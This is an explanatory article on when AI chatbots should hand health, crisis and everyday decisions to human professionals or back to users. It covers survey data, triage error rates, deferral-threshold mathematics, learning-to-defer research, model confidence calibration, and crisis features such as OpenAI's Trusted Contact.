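# Handing AI-mediated decisions to human professionals and back: safety questions, medical queries and everyday decisions

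## What it means to hand a decision over and back

A handover takes place when an AI system passes a question or decision to a human professional instead of settling it alone. A return takes place when the decision goes back to the person who asked, in a form that person can act on. Both matter because a general chatbot such as ChatGPT takes every kind of question through the same text box, and someone planning dinner and someone with chest pain both get a fluent reply. Somebody has to work out which of them needs a human, and this sorting is called routing. A question can go to the AI system, a professional, an emergency service or back to the user. Much of the vocabulary comes from triage, the sorting of patients by urgency that hospitals and telephone nurses have long practised.

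### How many people ask, and what they want humans to decide

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in late February and early March for its *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*. It found that 32% had turned to AI for physical or mental health advice in the past year. Health professionals (80%) and search engines (68%) were much more common sources. More relevant to handover, 16% of adults had used AI to help them decide whether to see a doctor or seek care at all, so AI played a part in whether a professional became involved. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a survey from June, 29% of chatbot users said they use chatbots for this purpose. Since 51% of adults use chatbots, that is about 15% of all adults, close to KFF's figure.

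In KFF's poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor, and 42% of those who had asked about their mental health said they followed up with a professional. Plenty of questions need no doctor, so a lack of follow-up is not necessarily a failure. But some users had no doctor to go to. Among those who used AI for health, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% (38% among users under 30) said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. If a chatbot tells such a person to see a doctor, no professional takes over the question. KFF (2026) reported in June that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

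Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), published in October from the same June survey of 3,488 adults, covers people's preferences for eight tasks. For each task, respondents could accept AI working on its own, accept it if a human does a final review, or reject it.

| Task | AI on its own (%) | AI with a human's final review (%) | Not open to AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
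| Scheduling an appointment | 29 | 44 | 18 |
| Translating for a patient | 26 | 52 | 12 |
| Ordering prescription refills | 17 | 53 | 21 |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 13 | 56 | 23 |
| Explaining lab results | 8 | 53 | 31 |
| Analyzing medical scans | 6 | 60 | 26 |
| Deciding on an insurance claim | 5 | 38 | 46 |
| Making a diagnosis | 3 | 47 | 41 |

Almost nobody wants an AI diagnosis that no human has reviewed, and even for scheduling, more people want a human check than would go without one. But Pew asked about AI inside the healthcare system, where staff could do the checking. A person using a chatbot alone has no reviewer unless somebody has arranged one, and half of chatbot users already use chatbots to figure out what is causing their symptoms.

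The kind of check people have in mind also matters. In a West Health-Gallup survey, 56% of patients were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions as long as their doctor could override them (Thompson, 2026, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*). A doctor could meet that condition without ever looking at the case.

### Six steps, three messages

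A question that reaches a human and comes back goes through six steps:

1. Detect: something in the message marks it as a question the AI system should not settle alone.
2. Route: the system, or its operator, picks who should deal with it.
3. Pass on the case: that person receives the information needed to decide.
4. Review: that person checks the case and makes a decision.
5. Return: the decision or the choice goes back to the user.
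6. Follow up: someone finds out what the user did and whether the situation has changed.

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that his family would be better off without him. He has not mentioned suicide, so the system has to detect the risk from a hint. ChatGPT may point him to a crisis line. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults that can also alert a friend or relative he has nominated in advance, provided that person has accepted. When OpenAI's automated monitoring detects a possible serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells him that it may notify his contact and suggests ways to start that conversation himself. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation. If they judge the concern serious, the contact gets a short notice by email, text message or in the app. The notice gives the general reason for concern, without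 any of the chat, and asks the contact to follow up by checking in with him. OpenAI aims to finish these reviews within an hour, but the announcement includes no figures on how often it does.

When a woman asks a chatbot about a new headache, detection instead means looking for warning signs, and her first message will rarely mention enough of them. Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, points out that a chatbot cannot tell what a particular person means by "bad headache". It has to ask. Those Nerdy Girls' *Is it ok to get medical advice from an AI chatbot?*, a guide from a science communication site, lists sudden loss of vision, balance or strength among the symptoms that need a human clinician right away, and tells anyone whose symptoms are the worst of their life to seek emergency care. If the woman has none of these symptoms, an ordinary appointment may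 be enough.

The rest of her path could resemble a trial at a Boston primary care clinic, described in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). One hundred patients with urgent care appointments first had a text chat with AMIE, a medical system from Google. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit, then saw the patient and made the decisions. Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the charts and found that AMIE's list had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. They did this check for the study, whereas follow-up in everyday care starts with safety-netting, which means telling the patient which changes should make her seek help, how soon and where. Clinic staff had also ruled out patients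 who needed emergency care before the trial began, so the riskiest sorting was already done.

The flight is the simplest case. A user asks an assistant with access to his airline account and credit card to move him to an earlier flight. The assistant finds a seat, but it costs $180 more and the new ticket is non-refundable. The assistant has to detect that he has not agreed to this cost. The user is entitled to make the decision, so no professional is needed. The assistant routes the choice back to him with the price, the times and what he would lose by changing his mind, then waits for him to review it and say yes or no. It follows up by checking that the airline has issued the new ticket and cancelled the old one. Answering one question takes him little effort, but if an assistant asks about every click, he will learn to approve without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue.

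### Who the humans are and what they may do

A clinician can examine the woman with the headache, order a scan, prescribe and take responsibility for her care. No one else on these paths can do all of that.

In the United States, people in distress can call, text or chat with the 988 Lifeline, a national suicide and crisis service. Its counsellors talk with them and try to agree on a way they can stay safe. 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to request emergency services, with or without the person's consent, if someone at imminent risk will not or cannot keep themselves safe, or if an attempt is already in progress. Under 2% of calls involve emergency services, and the caller agrees in over half of those dispatches, according to 988 Lifeline's *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters*.

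The trained safety reviewer at an AI company is the easiest of these people to misunderstand. The reviewer is not the user's doctor, and under Trusted Contact, the reviewer decides whether to send one short notice to one person. A user who learns that "a trained person" has looked at his conversation may wrongly think he is now in somebody's care. On its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, OpenAI warns users not to treat the feature as an emergency or crisis service, or as a replacement for mental health care.

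These differences help explain why some people receive much more information than others. The doctor in Boston got the whole transcript because she had to make a medical decision with it. The friend gets almost nothing, which protects the man's privacy and is enough for the friend to call him, the only thing the friend can do.

Users also keep some control. The man can remove his contact at any time, and the woman can ignore the advice to see a doctor. But only the traveller has the final say over the whole decision, since it is his money and his trip.

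### The two directions of error

Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, as when a chatbot advises rest and fluids for a headache caused by a bleed in the brain. Tanatarova reports a July 2026 lawsuit in which a Florida man who had a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) alleges that he almost died because ChatGPT's advice put him off seeking treatment. Over-triage means rating a case as more urgent than it is, as when a chatbot sends someone with a tension headache to the emergency department.

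Two further terms describe how well a system picks out the cases that need a human. Sensitivity is the share of those cases that the system catches. If 100 conversations contain a real sign of danger and the system flags 84 of them, its sensitivity is 84%. A false alarm is a case handed over unnecessarily, such as a flagged conversation in which the user was quoting song lyrics. The threshold is the estimated risk above which a system hands a question over. Lowering it catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms.

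Published figures for these errors need careful reading because studies define the errors differently. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) found only four eligible studies of triage tools that real patients had used. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage from 8% to 29%. In the Finnish study, for example, a symptom checker rated 151 of 877 patients as less urgent than a nurse did, yet the researchers classed 97.6% of its assessments as safe. They counted a lower rating as unsafe only when the nurse thought the case urgent and the tool did not, which happened with 21 patients. They reviewed those 21 cases individually and found no compromised safety.

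All four tools followed fixed rules or decision trees. No system built on machine learning or generative AI met the review's criteria, so these rates are weak evidence of how a modern chatbot would perform.

### Watching as it happens, or checking afterwards

A professional supervising an AI system live watches the conversation as it happens and can stop it. With asynchronous review, the professional checks the system's work afterwards, before the user receives any decision.

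In the Boston trial, a physician supervised each chat live over a shared screen, out of the patient's sight, and was instructed to step in for any of four reasons: immediate concern about harm to the patient or someone else, serious distress caused by the AI interaction, potential for clinical harm, or the patient's request to stop. Afterwards the physician talked with the patient and corrected any errors. This supervisor was never the doctor who saw the patient at the visit. Brodeur and colleagues report that no supervisor had to stop a chat. That is encouraging, but the trial had only 100 conversations. Even if 3% of chats needed to be stopped, a sample of 100 would include none about one time in twenty. The trial also excluded mental health complaints, so it offers no evidence about the man who writes at night. And every chat took a physician's full attention, which no service with millions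 of users could provide.

Asynchronous review is easier to fit into a working day. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a version of AMIE that takes the patient's history but gives no individual medical advice. A primary care physician must authorise the diagnosis or plan. The restriction on advice makes the delay tolerable, because the patient receives nothing to act on until a physician has reviewed it. But the wait itself would be a problem for someone in immediate danger.

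OpenAI's safety reviewers fit neither description well. They read after ChatGPT has already replied to the user, and their approval is needed only for the notice to the contact.

### When users do the routing themselves

Most health questions put to a chatbot never reach a reviewer, so the user often has to do the first sorting. Adam Rodman, an internist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and a senior author of the AMIE trial, has proposed a traffic-light system for this sorting. In Harvard Gazette's *Should you ask ChatGPT for medical advice?* (2026), he gives a green light to general questions whose answers depend little on the individual, such as a meal plan for a diabetic diet or the common side effects of a drug. Yellow questions need a doctor's involvement. He tells people not to ask red questions, such as how to manage a condition or whether the doctor has prescribed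 the right drug, because the answers depend on too much information the model lacks.

In the terms used above, green means the AI system answers, yellow means it helps and a handover follows, and red means the question should go straight to a clinician. The new headache is yellow. In Harvard Health's *AI in healthcare*, Rodman suggests asking the chatbot to interview you as a doctor would, so that it also asks about symptoms you don't have, and treating the result only as a first step before talking to a professional.

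The guide is sensible and easy to remember, but similar tasks can fall into different categories depending on the source. Harvard Health puts explaining lab reports and preparing for an appointment under green, while the Gazette interview puts preparing for a visit and making sense of a puzzling test result under yellow. In Pew's June survey, 39% of chatbot users use chatbots to help understand lab results, so many people are asking questions that could be green or yellow.

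A more serious problem is that the colours sort questions by how much context a good answer needs, not by urgency. A question about changing a long-term medicine is red, but it can usually wait for office hours. A question about a headache is yellow, but someone whose headache came on suddenly and is the worst of their life should go to an emergency department rather than consult a chatbot first.

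## How a system decides whether to hand a question over

With Rodman's colours, the user does the sorting. A service that sorts messages automatically has to estimate the probability, p, that each message needs a professional. The right threshold for p depends on how bad it is to hand over a message unnecessarily compared with failing to hand over one that needs a professional.

### Deriving the threshold

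Let M be the cost of missing a question that needed a professional, and R the cost of a needless handover, which includes the reviewer's time and the user's wait. If the system keeps the question, the expected cost is pM. If it hands the question over, the expected cost is (1 − p)R, because the handover turns out to be needless with probability 1 − p. Handing over is cheaper when

$$pM > (1-p)R, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p > \frac{R}{R+M}.$$

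The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a needless handover. If a miss is 200 times as bad, then M = 200, R = 1 and the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. The system should hand over a message even if 199 out of 200 messages like it are harmless. For a lower-stakes question where a miss is only four times as bad, the threshold is 20%.

The formula counts R only for unnecessary handovers, although a reviewer spends time on real cases too. If R is counted for every handover, the condition becomes pM > R and the threshold is R/M. This hardly changes the threshold when M = 200, but raises it from 20% to 25% when M = 4. The formula also assumes that the professional always gets the case right, which is a much bigger assumption and the reason for the research on learning to defer described below.

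Choosing M is the hard part, because nobody can look up how many needless reviews are as bad as one missed blood clot in the lung. But any service with a threshold has chosen a value for M, even if nobody wrote it down. A service that hands a question over only when the risk is above 10% treats a miss as nine times as bad as a needless review.

### Why most handovers are false alarms

In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are urgent. Its detector catches 95% of the urgent messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. This means it catches 950 urgent messages, misses 50, and flags 9,990 ordinary ones. Reviewers receive 10,940 messages, of which only about 9% are urgent. At three minutes each, the review takes about 547 hours.

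A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary messages can still produce ten false alarms for every real case when ordinary messages are far more common than urgent ones. If only 100 in a million messages were urgent, the same detector would catch 95 of them and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of handovers would be real. In a test set that is half urgent and half ordinary, 99% of its flags would be correct. If a developer reports only the 99% figure, a clinic learns almost nothing about the workload to expect.

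Handing questions over can still be worthwhile despite the false alarms. With M = 200 and R = 1, the total loss is about 20,000 (10,000 from the 50 misses and 9,990 from the needless reviews), compared with 200,000 if the system handed nothing over.

### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose the reviewers have only 200 hours. At three minutes per message, they can read 4,000 of the 10,940 messages the detector flagged, so the service has to raise its threshold until only 4,000 messages exceed it. The number of urgent messages it then misses depends on how well the risk scores separate urgent from ordinary messages. The example therefore needs one more invented assumption, that the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that they reproduce the 95% and 1% above.

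| Review hours | Messages reviewed | Threshold for p | Urgent messages caught | Urgent messages missed | Share of handovers that are urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 547 | 10,940 | 0.4% | 950 | 50 | 9% |
| 200 | 4,000 | 1.9% | 892 | 108 | 22% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 6.2% | 824 | 176 | 41% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 24% | 704 | 296 | 70% |

With 50 hours instead of 547, a much higher share of the messages reviewers open are urgent (70%), but the service misses almost six times as many urgent messages. A high share of real cases among handovers can simply mean that a service has too few reviewers.

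The threshold also shows how useful another hour of review would be. In that hour, a reviewer can read twenty more messages from just below the threshold. On average, about 0.4 of those messages are urgent when the threshold is 1.9%, compared with almost five when it is 24%.

*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of this rule. If a system may consult an expert on at most a share β of cases, it should do so on the β of cases where it expects the largest improvement, leaving out any where it expects none. Under such a cap, the threshold for review depends on how many other people are writing. With 200 hours of review and a million messages, a message with a 3% risk gets a reviewer. If two million messages arrive, the threshold rises to 6.2% and a reviewer no longer reads that message.

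Real reviewers also have a queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a system in which a language model answers questions and can pass any of them to a group of experts with limited time. In the model, the system should hand a question over when the expected harm from a wrong answer exceeds the combined burden of the review and the extra waiting it causes for later questions. That extra waiting grows with the backlog, so the system hands over fewer questions as the queue gets longer.

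The main experiments assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0.25 to a review, and 0.03 per round to each waiting question. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a question in each round. Without the waiting penalty, the system should hand over any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. With it, the cut-off given by the formula is at most about 69%, even when the queue is empty. Once eight questions are waiting, the queue is full and the system has to send out the AI's answer, however doubtful it is.

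That may be tolerable for the exam and maths questions in the experiments, but it would be a terrible way to treat someone describing an overdose. A service needs to keep such messages out of the general queue and have somewhere to send them when its own reviewers are busy, such as an emergency service or a crisis line.

Saketos and colleagues also address a problem that affects any system learning from its own handovers. The system can check whether the AI was right only on questions it hands over, once the expert has answered. A few lucky early answers can make the AI look reliable on some kind of question, so the system stops handing those questions over and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by using a pessimistic estimate of the AI's accuracy, which starts at zero and rises only as reviews are completed. For a health service, this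 suggests having someone review a sample of the conversations the AI kept, since those conversations include every question it should have handed over but didn't.

### Comparing the AI's error with the human's

The threshold formula takes it for granted that handing a question over solves the problem. Research on this assumption grew out of work on classifiers that can decline to answer. Chow (1957) studied machine recognition of characters and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described the best rejection rule, now known as Chow's rule. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the machine should reject a case when

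$$1 - \max_y P(y \mid x) > c,$$

where x is what the machine observes and P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right answer. The left side is simply the chance that the machine's best guess is wrong. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case with two possible answers and c = 0.2. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and rejects anything in between.

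Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody has these in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors. Even with exact probabilities, the rule would have another problem, because it applies the same penalty c to every rejected case, as if whoever takes over were equally good at all of them.

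*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so a rule based on its confidence sends those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. The model should also hand over cases it is fairly confident about if they belong to a type the doctor knows very well.

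Madras and colleagues propose learning to defer, which trains the model and its handover rule together and accounts for how well the human does. Older methods minimise the model's loss on the cases it keeps plus a fixed penalty for each case it passes on. Learning to defer replaces the fixed penalty with the human's own loss on that case. They prove that the two methods are equivalent if the human's loss is the same on every case. Chow's rule is therefore fine for a reviewer who is equally reliable at everything, which few people are.

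The most influential formulation is from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. A predictor h produces the AI's answer h(x), and a second function, the rejector r, decides who answers. If r(x) = 0 the AI's answer stands, and if r(x) = 1 the human's answer m does. With y as the right answer, the loss of the whole system is

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(x,y,h(x)\big)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0]+\ell_{\exp}(x,y,m)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=1]\Big].$$

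Here ℓ is the cost of the AI's answer and ℓ<sub>exp</sub> is the cost of handing over, which can include the price of the expert's time as well as the expert's mistakes. The indicator **1**[·] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so each case incurs only one of the two costs. If every mistake costs the same and the expert's time is free, the best rejector hands a case over when

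$$P(m=y \mid x) \ge \max_y P(y \mid x).$$

In words, the human should decide when the human is at least as likely to be right as the AI.

Including the earlier costs gives a more general threshold. If a mistake costs M whoever makes it and every review costs R, the system should hand a question over when the AI's chance of error exceeds the human's by more than R/M. If the human never makes mistakes, this reduces to the earlier rule, p > R/M, where p is the AI's chance of error.

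In an invented example, the AI is right 70% of the time on one kind of case and the doctor 60%. On a second kind, the AI is right 95% of the time and the doctor 99%. A system that hands over whenever the AI's confidence is below 80% gives the doctor the first kind and keeps the second, so the less accurate of the two decides every case. With M = 200 and R = 1, handing over the second kind would reduce the expected loss from mistakes by 8 per case and add 1 for the handover.

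### Training the AI and the handover rule together

A system can make fewer mistakes if its classifier learns together with its rejector, the part that decides when to hand a case over. The alternative is to train the AI as usual, estimate separately how often the human is right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the AI isn't flexible enough to learn everything. In their example, there are two groups of cases, and the expert handles the larger group perfectly. A simple classifier trained on all the cases has to fit both groups and classifies neither well. If it learns together with the rejector, it can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. This classifier would do badly if it handled every case alone, but the combined system makes far fewer mistakes.

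A computer can't easily minimise the loss above directly, so Mozannar and Sontag train on a substitute. They take a classifier with one output for each possible answer and add an extra output, ⊥, which stands for deferring. Let q be the probabilities that the classifier assigns to these outputs, which add up to 1. The substitute loss for one case is

$$L_{CE} = -\log q_y(x) - \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\perp}(x).$$

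Each training case raises the probability of the right answer. If the human also got the case right, it raises the probability of deferring too. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the output for each answer becomes proportional to the chance that the answer is right, and the extra output for deferring becomes proportional to the chance that the human is right. The system defers when the extra output is the largest, which reproduces the rule above.

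Later work has extended the method to several experts and fixed some of its weaknesses. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the earlier substitute losses lack realizable consistency, which means that minimising them may not find a perfect combination of predictor and rejector even if one exists among the models the training can choose from.

A more basic obstacle is that the rejector has to predict where the human will do better without having all the human's information. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rejector generally can't make the best choice when the human relies on information the system doesn't have. Suppose an AI answers 80% of a certain kind of message correctly. A doctor is right 95% of the time about patients she has treated for years and 55% of the time about strangers, and each group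 sends half the messages. The rejector can use only her average of 75%, so it never hands these messages over, and the system is right 80% of the time. If it could identify her own patients and handed their messages over, the system would be right 87.5% of the time. In this example, one extra field in the record would fix the problem, but much of what a doctor notices in the room is never recorded.

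Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, note that much of the research also assumes the same expert in training and in use. They propose a system that adapts to a new expert from a small number of past decisions. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses the further difficulty of reviewers who tire or change over time.

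The theory is good, but there is little evidence that it works for chatbots. Ramgolam and colleagues tested their system on image datasets with ten artificial experts, each always right on about 80% of the image categories and always wrong on the rest. Mozannar and Sontag used image, hate speech and chest X-ray data, and the X-ray experts were synthetic. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers because data on real ones was hard to get. No clinicians reviewed chatbot conversations in any of these experiments. To apply the method, a clinic would need many past cases with both its clinicians' decisions and the right answers. Nobody may ever know the right answer for some cases, such as a headache that went away by itself.

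The comparison is useful even without the training method. Before sending a category of question to reviewers, a service can use a sample of cases with known outcomes to check whether the reviewers do better than the AI.

### Where the estimate of p comes from

All these rules need an estimate of risk for each message. A service can get one from fixed rules, a separate classifier or the model's own confidence, and it can improve the estimate by asking the user another question first.

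Fixed rules are the easiest to inspect. A service might hand over every message that contains the word "overdose" or mentions chest pain together with breathlessness. Anyone can read the rule, and it gives the same result every time. But the man who tells ChatGPT that his family would be better off without him uses no word that an obvious keyword list would contain, and someone quoting song lyrics may use several. Keyword rules also don't rank their matches, so if reviewers have time for only half of them, the rule provides no way to choose which to review.

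Scoring rules solve this last problem, but they can't account for factors their designers left out. Pugnana and colleagues cite the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which uses nine variables to assess the risk from acute bleeding in the stomach or gut. The score doesn't include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which doctors consider when deciding whether to admit someone.

A separate classifier can learn from past cases and detect hints that contain no keyword. It also produces a score, so a service can adjust the threshold for handing a question over as its capacity changes. Its main weakness is that it can become less accurate when messages change after training, such as when people adopt new slang or a new drug comes on the market.

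In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) measured a decline of this kind in classifiers trained to flag exceptional cases. Their AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen exception above a randomly chosen ordinary case, fell from 0.71 on the training data to about 0.62 on new data that differed from it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The result is only loosely relevant to health questions, because the data were film ratings and an "exception" was a case where another model had made a large error. A classifier trained on messages that clinicians have labelled as dangerous has a more stable target. Still, a service that measured its classifier's sensitivity last year should measure it again.

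Doku also gives a simple check for any confidence score. Raising the confidence required before a system acts should make the remaining decisions more accurate. This fails if the system is right more often within some band of scores than above it. A developer can look for such bands in data the system hasn't trained on. In Doku's tests, including one on hospital records, confidence scores passed this check almost perfectly when the uncertainty came from too little data about a case. When people's tastes had changed over time, scores based on the amount of data did no better than declining cases at random.

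Asking a model how confident it is takes little extra computation, and for some models the answer is fairly accurate on average. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions. GPT-5 answered 82.8% correctly, with an average stated confidence of 80.9%. GPT-4o answered 78.4% correctly, with an average of 90.9%. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered about half correctly, with an average of 98.7%. Adding warnings that the clinical information might be incomplete barely lowered the models' stated confidence.

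The researchers then replaced the right answer to each question with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option in only 19.2% of cases, and GPT-4o in 38.2%. These figures probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because the questions still contained all their facts, and a model that could work out the missing answer had no accurate option to pick. GPT-5's average confidence fell to 69.1%, which suggests that the model detected some of the difficulty, but it still chose a wrong answer with high confidence in 18.6% of cases. None of the five models is a current flagship, so newer ones may do better.

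Even GPT-5's good average doesn't make its confidence usable with a threshold of 0.5%. Tahermazandarani and colleagues used a common method, checking confidence in bands ten percentage points wide. Every answer with a confidence between 90% and 100% falls into the same band, so the check can't distinguish a 0.5% chance of error from an 8% chance. Confidence also differs from p, because a chatbot can be almost certain, and right, that a user's symptoms need an ambulance. Its chance of being wrong is then tiny, even though the user urgently needs a human.

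Stated confidence is even less useful on harder questions. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested two small models on medical image questions. When a question needed several steps of clinical reasoning, the models' stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, even after training meant to improve it.

A related method has the model answer the same question many times and counts how often the answers agree. When Saketos and colleagues collected 20 answers per question, agreement was a useful guide to accuracy on maths problems but nearly useless on the medical questions in MedMCQA. When all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the larger of the two models they report was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A model that has learned something false will repeat it consistently. Both models were small, but their results are a reason not to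 choose a confidence method on maths problems and then use it for medicine.

### Asking before handing over

Sometimes neither the AI nor the professional has enough information, and handing the question over doesn't supply it. Pugnana and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the right answer depends on two facts, one known only to the machine and the other only to the human. Each is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them can do better. If the human tells the machine the missing fact, the machine is right every time. The missing information can also come from the user, who is usually easier to reach than a doctor.

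In another invented example, 10,000 people each send a message about a new headache, and 200 of them need a clinician, so p is 2%. That is above the 0.5% threshold, so the system should hand over all 10,000 messages. If it first asks whether the headache came on suddenly, 180 of the 200 people who need a clinician say yes, as do 980 of the other 9,800. p rises to about 16% among those who say yes and falls to about 0.2%, below the threshold, among those who say no. The system then hands over 1,160 messages and misses 20 people who need a clinician. With M = 200 and R = 1, the total loss is 9,800 if the system hands everything over. If it asks first, the loss is about half that, at 4,980, of which 980 comes from needless handovers and 4,000 from misses.

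A question is worth asking only if some possible answer would change what the system does, and this also applies to an assistant about to spend a user's money. People don't always answer. If two dozen more of the 200 went unnoticed because they closed the chat when asked a question, the saving in this example would be gone. Others will misunderstand the question, or play down a symptom because they hope it's nothing.

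The system also has to update its confidence estimate sensibly after each reply. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) introduced a benchmark for confidence estimates over several rounds of medical consultation and found that existing methods were unstable. Some methods that ask the model to state its confidence did better than the alternatives on two datasets but clearly worse on a third. A developer therefore can't assume that the estimate after four questions is better than the one after the first message.

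The system should act on some messages without asking anything first. If someone writes that the worst headache of their life began a minute ago, p is already far above the threshold and no likely answer would bring it below, so asking a question would only delay the advice to call an ambulance.

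## Safety questions: suicide, violence and other immediate danger

A sudden, terrible headache needs no follow-up question, but a message from a man who tells ChatGPT that his family would be better off without him is harder to assess. He may be planning to kill himself tonight, or he may have had a bad week and feel like a burden. A chatbot company can respond in five ways. Its software can detect the risk, change the reply and show the details of a crisis line. Its staff can read the conversation, and the company can tell someone outside. The suicide protocol of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, covers the first three. OpenAI takes all five steps, but it tells someone outside only for adults who have set this up beforehand and for teenagers whose parents have linked accounts.

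### From the message to the crisis line

Detection can run separately from the model that writes the replies. Anthropic's account of its work on user wellbeing describes a small AI model that scans active Claude.ai conversations for possible suicidal thoughts. It also flags fiction about suicide, so a novelist will sometimes see a banner with helpline details. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, users can dismiss the banner, and the company would rather offer support that someone doesn't need than miss someone who could use it. The threshold formula supports that choice, because a needless banner takes one click to dismiss, so R is tiny and the threshold should be very low.

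Once the banner has appeared, it doesn't return for about two hours. This spares the novelist repeated banners, but someone who dismisses a banner set off by a song lyric and mentions a real plan an hour later might not see another. Claude would then have to refer the person to help in its own reply, which Anthropic also trains it to do.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that since early 2023 the company has trained its models to refuse to give self-harm instructions, respond supportively and steer users towards help. Classifiers also block replies that break the rules. If someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT points them to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the UK and an international helpline directory elsewhere.

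OpenAI admits that these safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT may point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. This is serious because someone in distress may well write for hours. OpenAI has since worked on short safety summaries that record earlier warning signs. It reports that in its own tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases where the risk became clear only over time.

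Outside testers have found some strengths in Claude's replies. Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that assesses technology for families, reports that Claude gave crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and kept to its position when they pushed back or changed the subject. But Common Sense Media also concluded that a general assistant can't reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone to help. It advises teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support. (Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to be adults.)

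With a banner, the man has to call the helpline himself, and the counsellor who answers knows nothing about the conversation because Anthropic doesn't send chats to helplines. The banner can also offer a safety plan from Koko, a non-profit. The plan takes about five minutes and lists his warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Koko doesn't see his chats either. Not sharing the chats protects his privacy, but Anthropic's protocol has no step for finding out whether he called anyone.

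A service with its own crisis staff can do much more. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes a large national telehealth network whose software first filtered patients' messages by keyword, then scored the remaining ones with a simple statistical model and sent likely crises to specialists. In October 2022, it processed 102,471 messages. It caught 98% of the crisis messages, and about two thirds of its flags were correct. The median time before a specialist triaged a message fell from nine hours to 8 to 13 minutes. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes could have contributed, but the drop is very large. The network already had specialists to receive the messages, which a consumer chatbot lacks.

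### Trusted Contact, step by step

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched in May 2026, goes beyond the crisis line by alerting someone the user knows. Both people have to set this up beforehand.

The user must be at least 18 (19 in South Korea) and have a personal account, since OpenAI doesn't offer the feature in business, enterprise or education workspaces. He can name only one contact, who must also be an adult. The contact receives an invitation explaining the role and has one week to accept it. If the contact declines or the invitation expires, OpenAI tells the user so he can choose someone else. The contact can also leave the role later. A user who has nobody to ask, or who never thought to name someone while he was well, gets only the helpline details.

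OpenAI promises on its help page that no conversation will go to human review under this feature unless ChatGPT has first warned the user. He therefore has a chance to contact the friend himself, or presumably to remove the friend as his contact.

If the reviewers judge the concern serious enough to notify the friend, the notice leaves out what the man wrote, so the friend can't tell whether he mentioned a plan and will have to ask him. OpenAI's sample notice adds that the friend isn't responsible for keeping him safe or acting as a counsellor, and should call emergency services if worried about immediate danger.

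OpenAI has also changed its wording for the trigger, from self-harm in May to suicide on the current help page. If the practice changed with the wording, the feature no longer covers people who injure themselves without wanting to die.

OpenAI is right to warn users that this is not an emergency service. Even if the review is quick, the friend may be asleep. A call the next morning could still do a lot for someone who has felt hopeless for weeks, but a review that meets its one-hour target could come too late for someone who has already taken an overdose.

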